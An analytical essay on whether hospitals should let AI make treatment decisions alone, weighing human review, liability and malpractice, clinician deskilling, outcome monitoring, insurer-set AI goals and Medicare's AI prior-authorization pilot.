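If one kind of review fails, another may still work. A popular idea is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that its answer doesn't influence them. Schlicker and colleagues had half of their participants do this, and it didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, those who had judged first did worse (52% against 65%). Bihorac describes a trial with 70 American doctors in which it also made no significant difference to their scores whether they or the AI answered first. But when the AI was given the doctor's list first, its own answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the exchanges analysed, against 3% when it answered first. So an AI that has been given the doctor's opinion may not provide an independent second opinion.

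Giving doctors better explanations of an AI's advice has had mixed results. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists did best when a model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed three doctors the reasoning of an AI that looked things up and displayed its searches. The doctors preferred it in 84% of 315 cases, yet still trusted some of its wrong answers. Explanations that increase doctors' trust in an AI help only if they do so mainly when the AI is right.

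A warning about the specific case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

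That is good evidence that a check can be improved, at least when half of the advice is wrong, which is far more than in the hypothetical hospital. But other AI models supplied the warning about each case, and a hospital could use them to hold back doubtful orders automatically and ask a doctor only about those.

Having people check only the uncertain cases could answer much of the objection to human review. Suppose the hospital's AI marks 100 of its 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and 20 of its 30 errors are among them.

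| Decisions | AI's errors | AI's accuracy | c/f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 uncertain | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 900 others | 10 | 98.9% | 89 |

The hospital's reviewers are about 15 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one. That is enough for their review to help with the uncertain decisions, but on the others they would do more harm than good. If they check only the uncertain ones, they correct six errors and spoil about two right decisions, so 26 patients are harmed, fewer than with full review or none. The doctors would also have ten times as long for each case, which might help them catch more errors.

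The benefit depends on how well the AI can identify the decisions it is likely to get wrong. If it marked 100 decisions at random, they would contain about three errors, and the reviewers would again do more harm than good. Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for doctors. The AI that Zeltzer and colleagues studied withheld its advice in 133 visits because its confidence was too low on whether the patient needed emergency care. The researchers left those visits out of their comparison, so their results can't show whether doctors did better than the AI in the cases that selective review would send to them.

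Selective review also offers little protection when an AI is confident and wrong, as it might be after a faulty update. If such a fault cut the hospital AI's accuracy to 60%, it would make 400 wrong decisions in 1,000. Reviewers who checked every decision, with the same accuracy as now, would correct 120 errors and spoil about 12 right decisions, saving a net 108 patients from harm. But full review causes ten extra injuries per 1,000 patients when the AI is working properly, so it would be worth keeping as a safeguard only if faults this bad went uncorrected for more than about one month in twelve.

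Reviewers might not notice when an AI becomes less accurate. In the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, the AI's accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero, and afterwards only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, may be better placed to detect such faults than a doctor with one patient and little time.

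## Who answers for a harmful decision?

Even under AI-alone care, 30 of the hypothetical hospital's 1,000 patients suffer serious harm, and some of them will want to know who is responsible. A patient whose doctor chose the wrong dose can ask that doctor to explain, file a complaint, or sue. If an AI chose the dose and nobody looked at the case, it is much less clear whom to ask. Many people see this as a reason to have a human approve every decision.

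### Control, knowledge and blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary idea that it is fair to blame people only for what they controlled. To have had control, they must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently. Under this rule, someone is responsible for the harm that most machines cause. If you use a candle normally and burn your house down, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

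With a machine that learns, the rule may leave no one responsible. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict how the machine will behave once it has adapted to its surroundings. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A false diagnosis of cancer harms a healthy person, but the designers chose the less dangerous kind of error, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame them. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

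Matthias's argument fits most medical AI less well than it fits his own examples, because he was most worried about machines that keep learning while people use them. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, point out that developers usually train a system before releasing it and then don't change it until the next version. Developers can test a fixed version on thousands of cases and learn roughly how often it goes wrong, though not which patient it will harm. Matthias dismissed such statistics as no help in deciding who is responsible, but that seems too quick. A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 3% complication rate doesn't know who will suffer the complications either, but still has to justify the risk.

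Ignorance also excuses people only if they took reasonable steps to find out. In Habli and colleagues' version of the two conditions, lost control excuses people unless they were reckless, and ignorance excuses them unless they were negligent. A hospital that never checked its AI's results can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know they were bad.

### One wrong dose

Suppose the hospital lets a system like the sepsis adviser set doses by itself. According to Habli and colleagues, the adviser's model leaves out the patient's earlier states, so it might call for sudden dose changes that go against usual practice. One night the system triples a woman's dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The drug narrows her blood vessels so much that she loses three fingers.

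The doctor on duty was with another patient and never saw the order. She neither controlled the dose nor knew about it, so it would be unfair to blame her unless she had ignored an alarm or put the woman on the system knowing it was unsuitable for her.

The hospital's managers had more control than anyone. They chose the system, allowed it to act without approval, and could have capped how much a dose could change in four hours. If they never asked about the sudden changes, or knew about them and set no cap, the woman can fairly blame them. But they may have set a cap that experts considered safe, reviewed the results every week, and been unlucky.

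The developer knew that the model ignored earlier doses. The developer is to blame if it concealed this or failed to test the consequences. If it clearly warned the hospital, much of the responsibility moves to the hospital, much as Matthias thinks a manufacturer passes control of a machine to its user by providing an operating manual.

That leaves the regulator, which allowed hospitals to use the system. Its officials couldn't have known about this woman, but they would share the blame if they had ignored reports of 20 similar injuries in other hospitals.

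So there is a responsibility gap only if all four took reasonable care. Habli and colleagues think that nobody involved with such a system robustly meets the traditional conditions for accountability, but in many real cases somebody will have been careless at an earlier stage. Medicine already has plenty of harm without blame, such as a severe reaction to a drug in a patient with no known allergies. AI adds a new kind of case, in which nobody is to blame for an act that could have been a doctor's fault. A doctor who tripled the dose in one step might well have been careless, and the woman could have held the doctor responsible. When an AI does it, she may find only people who each made a reasonable contribution to a bad result.

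### A signature on every order

Matthias rejected "the trivial solution" of having a doctor approve each dose. He argued that the cancer program was meant for places with no expert to check it, and that nobody would need the machine if every machine came with an expert. The second reason doesn't apply to an AI that outperforms the experts. But the shortage of experts also exists, in a milder form, in a hospital where doctors have 30 seconds for each order.

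A doctor who approves an order without the time or information to judge it has barely more control over the dose than one who never saw it, yet her name is on the order. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who has studied automation in aviation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and protect the company that built the system.

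A contract can help to put doctors in that position. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That may have accurately described how doctors used the tool, but a developer can put the same clause in any contract, even if doctors don't have time to make those decisions.

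Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, asked Wachter whether this role is fair to the physician. As Wachter recounts in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), she described a doctor who has learned to trust an AI that seems human and has been right the last 20 times. When the AI then goes wrong, the doctor is left "holding the bag". Twenty right answers are weaker evidence of reliability than they feel. An AI that is wrong 3% of the time, like the hospital's, gets 20 in a row right more than half the time, and one that is wrong 10% of the time does so about 12% of the time. But people do learn trust this way, and a hospital that gives doctors this job should expect them to trust the AI after a run of right answers.

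Under hybrid care, the hospital's doctors let 21 of the AI's wrong decisions through in every 1,000. It would be fair to blame them for those that a competent doctor with the same time and information would have caught, such as an order for a drug to which the patient has just said she is allergic. For the rest, the patient can name the doctor who signed in a complaint, but that doctor didn't really make the decision. Requiring approval closes the responsibility gap only if the doctor has enough time and information to exercise judgement, and otherwise just hides it.

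### How jurors treat a doctor who disagreed

The law could in principle make allowances for a doctor in this position, but jurors might not. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this in a study in *NEJM AI*. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 ordinary people judged two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, a lung cancer in a patient who died. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI that had read the same scan.

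| Brain bleed case: what participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). They were again less likely to do so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

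Some of this difference is reasonable. Ignoring a warning is usually worse than missing something without one, and the AI's finding suggests that the bleed was visible. But jurors see only the cases in which the warning was correct, because nobody sues over a dismissed false alarm. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that an AI flags nine of those and a tenth of the normal scans. Of its 108 flags, 99 would be false, so radiologists would be right to dismiss 11 out of every 12.

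That is why the AI's error rate matters to the defence. The rate in the table is the share of scans marked normal by the AI that are actually abnormal. Hearing it reminded people that such bleeds are easy to miss. Bernstein thinks many people assume AI "gets everything perfect", and says that those who learn otherwise have more sympathy for radiologists who disagree with it.

Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages may differ in a courtroom. If the pattern holds, a cautious radiologist will order another scan whenever the AI flags something. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which costs money and frightens patients.

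A later study by the same group suggests that a doctor's procedure matters too. Penn State reports that mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than when the radiologist had read it twice. But a procedure that impresses jurors doesn't necessarily help patients. In the heart sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people who recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's were no more accurate overall. A hospital could end up paying for second readings that mainly protect its doctors in court.

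Blame also seems to fall on doctors well beyond radiology. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers thought responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls the technology. Elish describes a very similar shift.

### When ignoring the AI becomes negligence

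Froomkin and colleagues expect malpractice law to push doctors out of treatment decisions. American courts ask whether a doctor showed the ordinary skill and judgement of a reasonably competent doctor in a similar position. That standard rises when better tools spread, as it did with X-rays for injuries. Courts have occasionally required more than the profession's usual practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap test for glaucoma, although eye doctors didn't routinely test people that young. The ruling drew much criticism, and no other court followed it directly.

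Froomkin and colleagues think an AI could become part of the standard of care faster than most inventions, because a clinic can send its data to a program running elsewhere instead of installing an expensive machine. Once the AI is demonstrably better than doctors, a clinic that doesn't use it can lose in court, and a doctor who overrides it takes "a terrible malpractice risk". A hospital would then be paying for both the AI and a doctor afraid to contradict it, and would sooner or later stop paying for the doctor.

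They don't welcome this. If AI made the decisions in nearly all medical records, later systems would learn from the choices of earlier ones, and nobody might notice that a treatment was second-rate. So they want the law to define good care as AI decisions with meaningful review by a doctor, though they concede that this would be expensive.

In the hypothetical hospital, it would also mean ten more serious injuries per 1,000 patients, for the sake of future patients. There should be less harmful ways to keep human decisions in the records. If 50 patients in every 1,000 agreed to let doctors decide alone, and the AI treated the other 950, about 31 would be seriously injured, which is one more than under AI-alone care, rather than ten more.

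Froomkin and colleagues also consider a narrower rule, under which a doctor must consult the AI but can be sued for overruling it only if grossly negligent. Doctors would then no longer fear disagreeing with the AI. They would probably also reject more of its correct diagnoses, as Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge.

Their prediction may be too simple. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors have a duty to rely on an AI only where an institution has endorsed it and they know enough about it to judge whether it suits the particular patient. Better average results alone don't create that duty. This seems the better rule, since a system can be superior on average and still be bad for people with rare diseases. But the mock juries suggest that doctors have reason to defer to AI even if courts adopt this rule.

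The change would also be bad for some injured patients. Malpractice law doesn't compensate people just because treatment went badly, and Froomkin and colleagues expect fewer successful claims against those who rely on AI once it becomes the standard of care. The woman who lost her fingers could then be owed nothing because everyone had followed the standard.

### Who should pay

One remedy is to make developers liable, because they can correct a fault for every patient at once, which no individual doctor can do. Nashville Medical News reported that the AMA adopted a policy years ago stating that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and must accept it. Suing developers is hard, though. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School says patients may struggle to learn how a system works, propose a reasonable alternative design,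 or prove that the AI caused the injury. The developer and the hospital may also blame each other, or may have signed a contract that shifts liability between them. Mello is more confident that courts can resolve such questions.

Injured patients could seek compensation more easily if the hospital were liable first and could then recover its costs from the developer. They would need to sue only the hospital, which chose the system and set its limits. Small hospitals would need insurance against a rare fault that injured many people at once.

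According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Doctors, too, want to be liable for less. In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be liable for its errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a framework the AMA published in October also targets contracts that make others cover the vendor's losses.

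The AMA has a good case when doctors had no way to spot the problem, since it would be unfair to blame them. In one of its examples, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to check.

But much depends on what "as intended" means. If a developer's instructions tell doctors to verify every recommendation, then a doctor who missed an error arguably didn't use the product as intended and so loses the protection. The sentence that protected the developer in Alabama could have the same effect here. A good law would have to account for what doctors could realistically check, whatever the instructions require.

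The shield could also make doctors more deferential. A doctor who follows the AI would be protected, while one who overrides it would still face jurors like those in Bernstein's study. In the hypothetical hospital, this deference would help patients, because doctors who approved everything would harm 30 people instead of 40. But their review would add nothing, so it would be hard to justify paying for it. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the AMA's view that doctors should keep control of the decision. If that control is valuable partly because doctors have to answer for the results, as Parsons and Rodman argue, then reducing their liability weakens that reason for keeping it.

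No-fault compensation avoids most of these disputes because an injured patient has to show that treatment caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. New Zealand already compensates people for treatment injuries this way. No-fault compensation also suits cases where nobody is to blame, and Matthias mentions tax and insurance as ways for society to share the cost of such accidents.

A no-fault scheme can also give hospitals better incentives. Suppose each serious injury costs $100,000 to compensate, and that patients can prove fault in 10 of the 40 injuries under hybrid care but in 15 of the 30 under AI-alone care, because jurors judge machines more harshly.

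| Hospital's cost per 1,000 patients | Hybrid care | AI-alone care |
|---|---|---|
| It pays only where patients prove fault | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
| It pays for every serious injury | $4.0 million | $3.0 million |

If the hospital pays only for proven fault, it saves money by choosing the arrangement that injures more people. But if the obstacles Cohen lists made cases about an AI nearly impossible to win, hospitals would have a financial reason to delegate even to a bad one. Paying for every injury removes both incentives, but only if each hospital's contribution depends on its own record. The scheme would also have to separate injuries caused by treatment from those caused by the disease, which is often difficult. Hospitals would also have a reason not to report injuries.

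### Someone who can explain

Money would help the woman pay for care and make up for lost work. She may also want to know why it happened, to hear someone admit it was wrong, and to be sure it won't happen to anyone else.

An AI may be better than a doctor at not repeating a harmful mistake. A doctor who learns from a mistake becomes safer for her own patients, while a developer that fixes a fault causing sudden dose changes protects patients in every hospital that uses the system. But somebody has to notice the injury, trace it to the model and insist on the repair, and this might not happen if a compensation fund simply pays each claim.

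Explaining the decision is harder. Froomkin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a hospital relying on a neural network could say little about a particular decision beyond how often the program is right. Today's models can write out reasons, but these may not be what produced the answer. The same is true of people to some extent, and a doctor defending a decision in court may be constructing her reasons afterwards. Still, she can tell the patient what she believed and what she was trying to do. For Matthias, calling a person responsible means partly that she can give this kind of account. It also means that she is a fitting target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude, and it makes little sense to resent a dosing program.

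A hospital could name someone to answer for the decision to let an AI choose doses. Having a doctor click "approve" wouldn't be enough, because that doctor couldn't explain the dose either. The named person would meet the woman, tell her that no doctor chose her dose, explain why the hospital had let an AI choose it and what the hospital knew about the risks, and apologise if the limits were too loose. Some patients would find this a poor substitute for a doctor who had thought about them individually, but it would at least be honest, and they could question someone who had a real choice. The hospital would also have to give that person the power to tighten the limits or suspend the service, or they would become another crumple zone, blamed for harm they couldn't prevent.

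## Can control be taken back, and who holds it?

A hospital can give someone the power to suspend its AI, but that power does little good if nobody notices when the AI goes wrong, or if the doctors who should take over can no longer do so. Good average results today don't rule out either problem. Doctors who rely on an AI may lose skills. A fault in a model that many hospitals share reaches all their patients at once. Patients and treatments also change over the years, until they no longer resemble the ones developers tested the AI on.

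### Do doctors lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI for spotting growths. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors sometimes worked with it and sometimes without it.

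The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

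Other things changed at the same time, though. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study period rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference.

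The results of the examinations with AI make it more likely that the patients differed between the two periods. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before they had it, even though a meta-analysis of 20 trials found that such systems raise the rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them have already become worse at working without it. Both explanations could be partly true.

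It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or paid less attention. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That seems more likely than doctors with an average of 27 years' experience losing the ability to recognize adenomas within three months. The difference matters to a hospital that may need its doctors to take over, because attention might return within days, while a lost skill needs retraining.

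*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a longer study in Japan, followed one centre that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. By contrast with the Polish study, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline among 4,712 matched patients, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved there.

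A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a gloomier conclusion from the Japanese data. Doctors found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate without AI as with it, and the letter proposes that the AI distracts them with tiny growths that hardly matter. The difference is too large to be chance. But the researchers hadn't assigned patients to rooms at random, and invasive cancer is fairly conspicuous, so the rooms without AI may have received more people who had it. The letter is still right that the adenoma rate is a process measure and could hold steady while doctors missed more of the growths that kill people.

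### An argument that both sides use

Doctors usually raise deskilling as an objection to delegation. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. In their JAMA essay, Emanuel and his co-authors use the same worry to argue for delegation, since there is less reason to let doctors overrule an AI if they have lost skill.

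The Polish doctors were working under hybrid care when their detection rate fell. If the AI caused the drop, keeping doctors involved doesn't preserve their skill. A hospital could accept ten extra injuries per 1,000 patients to keep its doctors involved, and find a few years later that they couldn't manage without the AI anyway. Deskilling is therefore a weak argument for hybrid care and a better one for making sure that some doctors regularly work without AI.

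Some skills may not be worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that younger colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they rarely need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of those complications too. But surgeons who could open an abdomen were still working throughout those years. An AI might take over a task much faster, and fail before anyone has developed an alternative.

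Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, think the practical danger depends on how often the AI fails and for how long, how urgent the treatment is, and what else doctors could do. They expect the first generation of doctors who work with AI to keep more of the old skills than later generations. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the problem facing those later generations "never-skilling", when people fail to develop an ability because the AI does the work that would have taught them. A doctor who is out of practice may recover with a refresher course, but one who never learned the skill may need years of training.

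In the hypothetical hospital, doctors deciding alone harm 50 patients in 1,000, and the AI deciding alone harms 30. Suppose that after ten years of AI-alone care, doctors deciding alone would harm 80, and that a fault then raises the AI's figure to 70. The doctors of ten years earlier could have taken over and reduced the harm. Suspending the AI now would increase it, so the managers would have to keep a faulty system running, even though they would still have full legal power to switch it off.

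If 50 patients in every 1,000 agreed to let doctors decide alone, as suggested earlier for keeping human decisions in medical records, some doctors would also get practice at making decisions without AI. Not every doctor would, so the hospital would have to choose which treatments it most needs to be able to provide without AI.

### When one fault reaches everyone

An incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, but Sparrow and Hatherley point out that a faulty AI could harm hundreds of thousands. They explain that many hospitals might end up using the same system because, if one is better than the others, each hospital has a moral reason to choose it for its patients. The most popular system may also collect the most data, which lets its developer improve it further.

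Sparrow and Hatherley would like hospitals to have a second system as a backup, though they admit that this is expensive and sometimes impossible. Dividing patients between two systems lets a hospital compare their results, notice when one gets worse, and move its patients to the other. A backup could therefore do some of what hospitals now rely on doctors to do. If the two systems fail equally often, though, dividing patients between them doesn't by itself reduce the average number harmed.

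How much harm a fault does depends mostly on how long it lasts. Suppose that several hospitals like the hypothetical one share an AI and together treat 100,000 patients a year. AI-alone care harms 3,000 of them and hybrid care would harm 4,000, so delegation avoids 1,000 injuries a year while the AI works properly. Then a faulty update raises the AI's rate of harm from 30 to 100 per 1,000 patients, and the rate stays there until someone notices.

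| Who notices the fault | Time until they do | Extra patients harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, once enough complaints have accumulated | Three months | about 1,750 |
| Analysts who monitor patients' outcomes | One month | about 580 |
| Doctors who review every decision | One week | about 135 |

Compared with waiting for complaints, having doctors review the AI's decisions spares about 1,615 patients per fault. But review also leads to 1,000 injuries a year, so it prevents more harm than it causes only if such faults occur more often than about 0.6 times a year (1,000 divided by 1,615), or roughly once every 19 months. That is a high rate of serious faults, but not an absurd one for software that changes often.

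If the hospitals monitor outcomes and find the fault within a month, review spares only about 450 patients per fault. Such faults would then have to occur more than 2.2 times a year for review to be worthwhile. Reviewers would also correct some of the wrong decisions before anyone identified the fault, but at their usual accuracy this only lowers the threshold to about 2.0. So hospitals may have a decent reason to keep case-by-case review if they don't track patient outcomes, but much less of one if they do.

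The assumption that doctors would notice within a week is optimistic, because few participants in the heart sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues noticed that the AI's performance had declined. If doctors also took a month, their review would add almost nothing to outcome monitoring.

### What monitoring can miss

A fault this bad should be easy to find in the figures. The hospitals treat about 1,920 patients a week, and about 58 of them normally suffer serious harm, give or take about eight by chance. The fault would raise that number to 192. The analysts need a month only because injuries take time to appear and be recorded.

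For some illnesses a month is far too short, since a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. Hospitals would have to watch for earlier signs, such as a sudden drop in the share of scans that the AI marks as suspicious. A drop wouldn't prove that the AI was missing cancers, but it would be a good reason to have someone recheck the scans.

The total number of people harmed can also hide a fault that affects a small group. Suppose a fault affects only dialysis patients, who are 1,000 of the 100,000 patients, and harms half of them instead of 3%. The weekly number of people harmed would rise from about 58 to about 67, which would look like an ordinary bad week. But among the 19 or so dialysis patients treated each week, nearly ten would be harmed, up from fewer than one. The people monitoring the system therefore have to think of the right groups of patients and check each one separately.

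Gradual drift is harder to detect than a sudden fault. A laboratory may buy a machine that gives slightly higher readings, or doctors may start prescribing a drug that didn't exist when the developer trained the AI. The AI doesn't adjust, so its decisions suit patients a little less well each year. If harm rises from 30 to 40 per 1,000 patients over three years, the change in any one week is too small to notice.

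If harm rose, managers would also struggle to tell whether the AI had become worse or the patients sicker. They could check the rate of harm among patients who let doctors decide alone. If that rate had stayed at 50 per 1,000, the AI would be the more likely cause. If it had risen too, the patients might be sicker, but the doctors might also be out of practice.

### Steering treatment without anyone noticing

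Even when an AI works exactly as intended, somebody chose its goals. When doctors decide less, those goals affect more patients, and the people who chose them may work for a software company or an insurer that patients have never dealt with.

Take the two cancer treatments from earlier. A saves more lives, B causes fewer lasting side effects, and B is better for patients whose d is above 0.2, meaning that they think the side effect is more than a fifth as bad as death. Suppose that B costs $40,000 more, and that an insurer has the AI count $1 million of spending as equal to one life. That subtracts 0.04 from B's score:

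- A = 0.90 − 0.30d
- B = 0.85 − 0.05d − 0.04

The AI now recommends B only to patients whose d is above 0.36. A patient whose d is 0.3 should get B, which scores 0.835 against 0.81 for A, but the subtraction lowers B's score to 0.795, so the patient gets A.

A doctor who reviewed this decision would probably approve it, because A is a respectable treatment that gives the best chance of survival. The change might even look like an improvement in outcome monitoring, because more patients would survive. Unless the analysts also asked about side effects and what patients had wanted, nobody would see that the insurer had saved money at patients' expense.

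Weighing costs isn't wrong in itself, since money spent on one patient isn't available for another, and public health systems often do it openly. The problem here is that the patient doesn't know about the $1 million and can't object to it. A regulator could require companies to publish such numbers. It could also test the system by submitting the same invented patient under two different insurers and checking whether the recommendation changes.

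### Medicare's experiment with AI approval

The American government is testing this kind of influence on a large scale. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, has traditionally paid for most treatments without prior approval. In a pilot that began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, private companies check whether certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, meet Medicare's rules. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

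*Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), published by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules. A company may let its AI approve requests alone, but a human clinician must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor may still give the treatment, but Medicare may not pay for it, and many patients can't afford to. On Liu and Liu's scale of delegation, the doctor has lost no control, because no AI has taken over the treatment decision, but the patient may still go without the injection the doctor chose.

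Each company earns a percentage of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, so it earns nothing directly from an approval. To guard against needless refusals, CMS lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like and reduces the pay of companies that do badly in audits. A company also loses its payment for any refusal that is reversed. These safeguards help, but reversals depend on patients and doctors continuing to contest refusals. If a company wrongly refuses 100 patients and 20 of them get the decision reversed, it keeps its payment for the other 80 unless an audit leads to a penalty.

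CMS considered it infeasible to measure quality for each type of treatment, so it plans to track broader measures such as unplanned hospital stays, deaths and new painkiller prescriptions. Someone who is refused an injection and puts up with the pain may not show up in any of these.

The case for the pilot is serious. Doctors paid for each treatment have a reason to give too many, and CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. An earlier approval scheme, for repeated ambulance journeys, cut spending without a measurable increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. A patient who avoids a useless operation is better off, even though the doctor has lost some control.

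According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), patients in the six pilot states received 15% fewer of the steroid injections and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments than expected from trends elsewhere. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary".

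The launch also went badly. CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies during the first three months, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed three. CMS told another that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Hospitals in Washington State said that approval now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start, and the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary treatment. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the wider set of records includes reports of harm to patients.

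The public knows about these letters because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. A private insurer's complaints to its software supplier would probably have stayed private. Congress can also end the pilot. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, though a House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot. Lawmakers may return to the question when the current spending law expires on 11 December. This is a slow way to take back control, but patients have no vote when a private insurer does the same thing.

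### Did doctors have this control to begin with?

GMJ News' *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a reply from Frances Mei Hardin, who argues that insurers, paperwork and productivity targets were limiting doctors' judgement long before AI, and that AI mostly reflects those constraints. Hardin is right that AI shouldn't be compared with a doctor who was free to choose whatever suited the patient, because some of the control that doctors fear losing to AI went to insurers years ago. CMS notes that private Medicare plans already require approval for far more treatments than the traditional programme does.

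But AI can extend those old constraints by making reviews cheaper. CMS chose treatments for the pilot that cost more than reviewing the request. An insurer has no financial reason to spend $50 reviewing a $40 blood test, but if an AI can do the review for $1, the insurer can question nearly everything a doctor orders. CMS cites an estimate that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work of approvals, so insurers could find many more decisions worth controlling.

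If AI saves doctors time, hospital managers will decide how to use it, not the doctors or the AI. Enthusiasts hope that doctors will spend more time with patients, but Sparrow and Hatherley expect many hospitals to treat more people instead, because managers can count patients more easily than they can measure care. Treating more people may be the better choice when the waiting list is long.

### Doing a task and governing

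In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, responded to an article about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he rejected, from letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He argued that automating tasks could save lives, but that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Anthropic sells AI that does such tasks, so Amodei has an interest in making this distinction, but it is still useful here.

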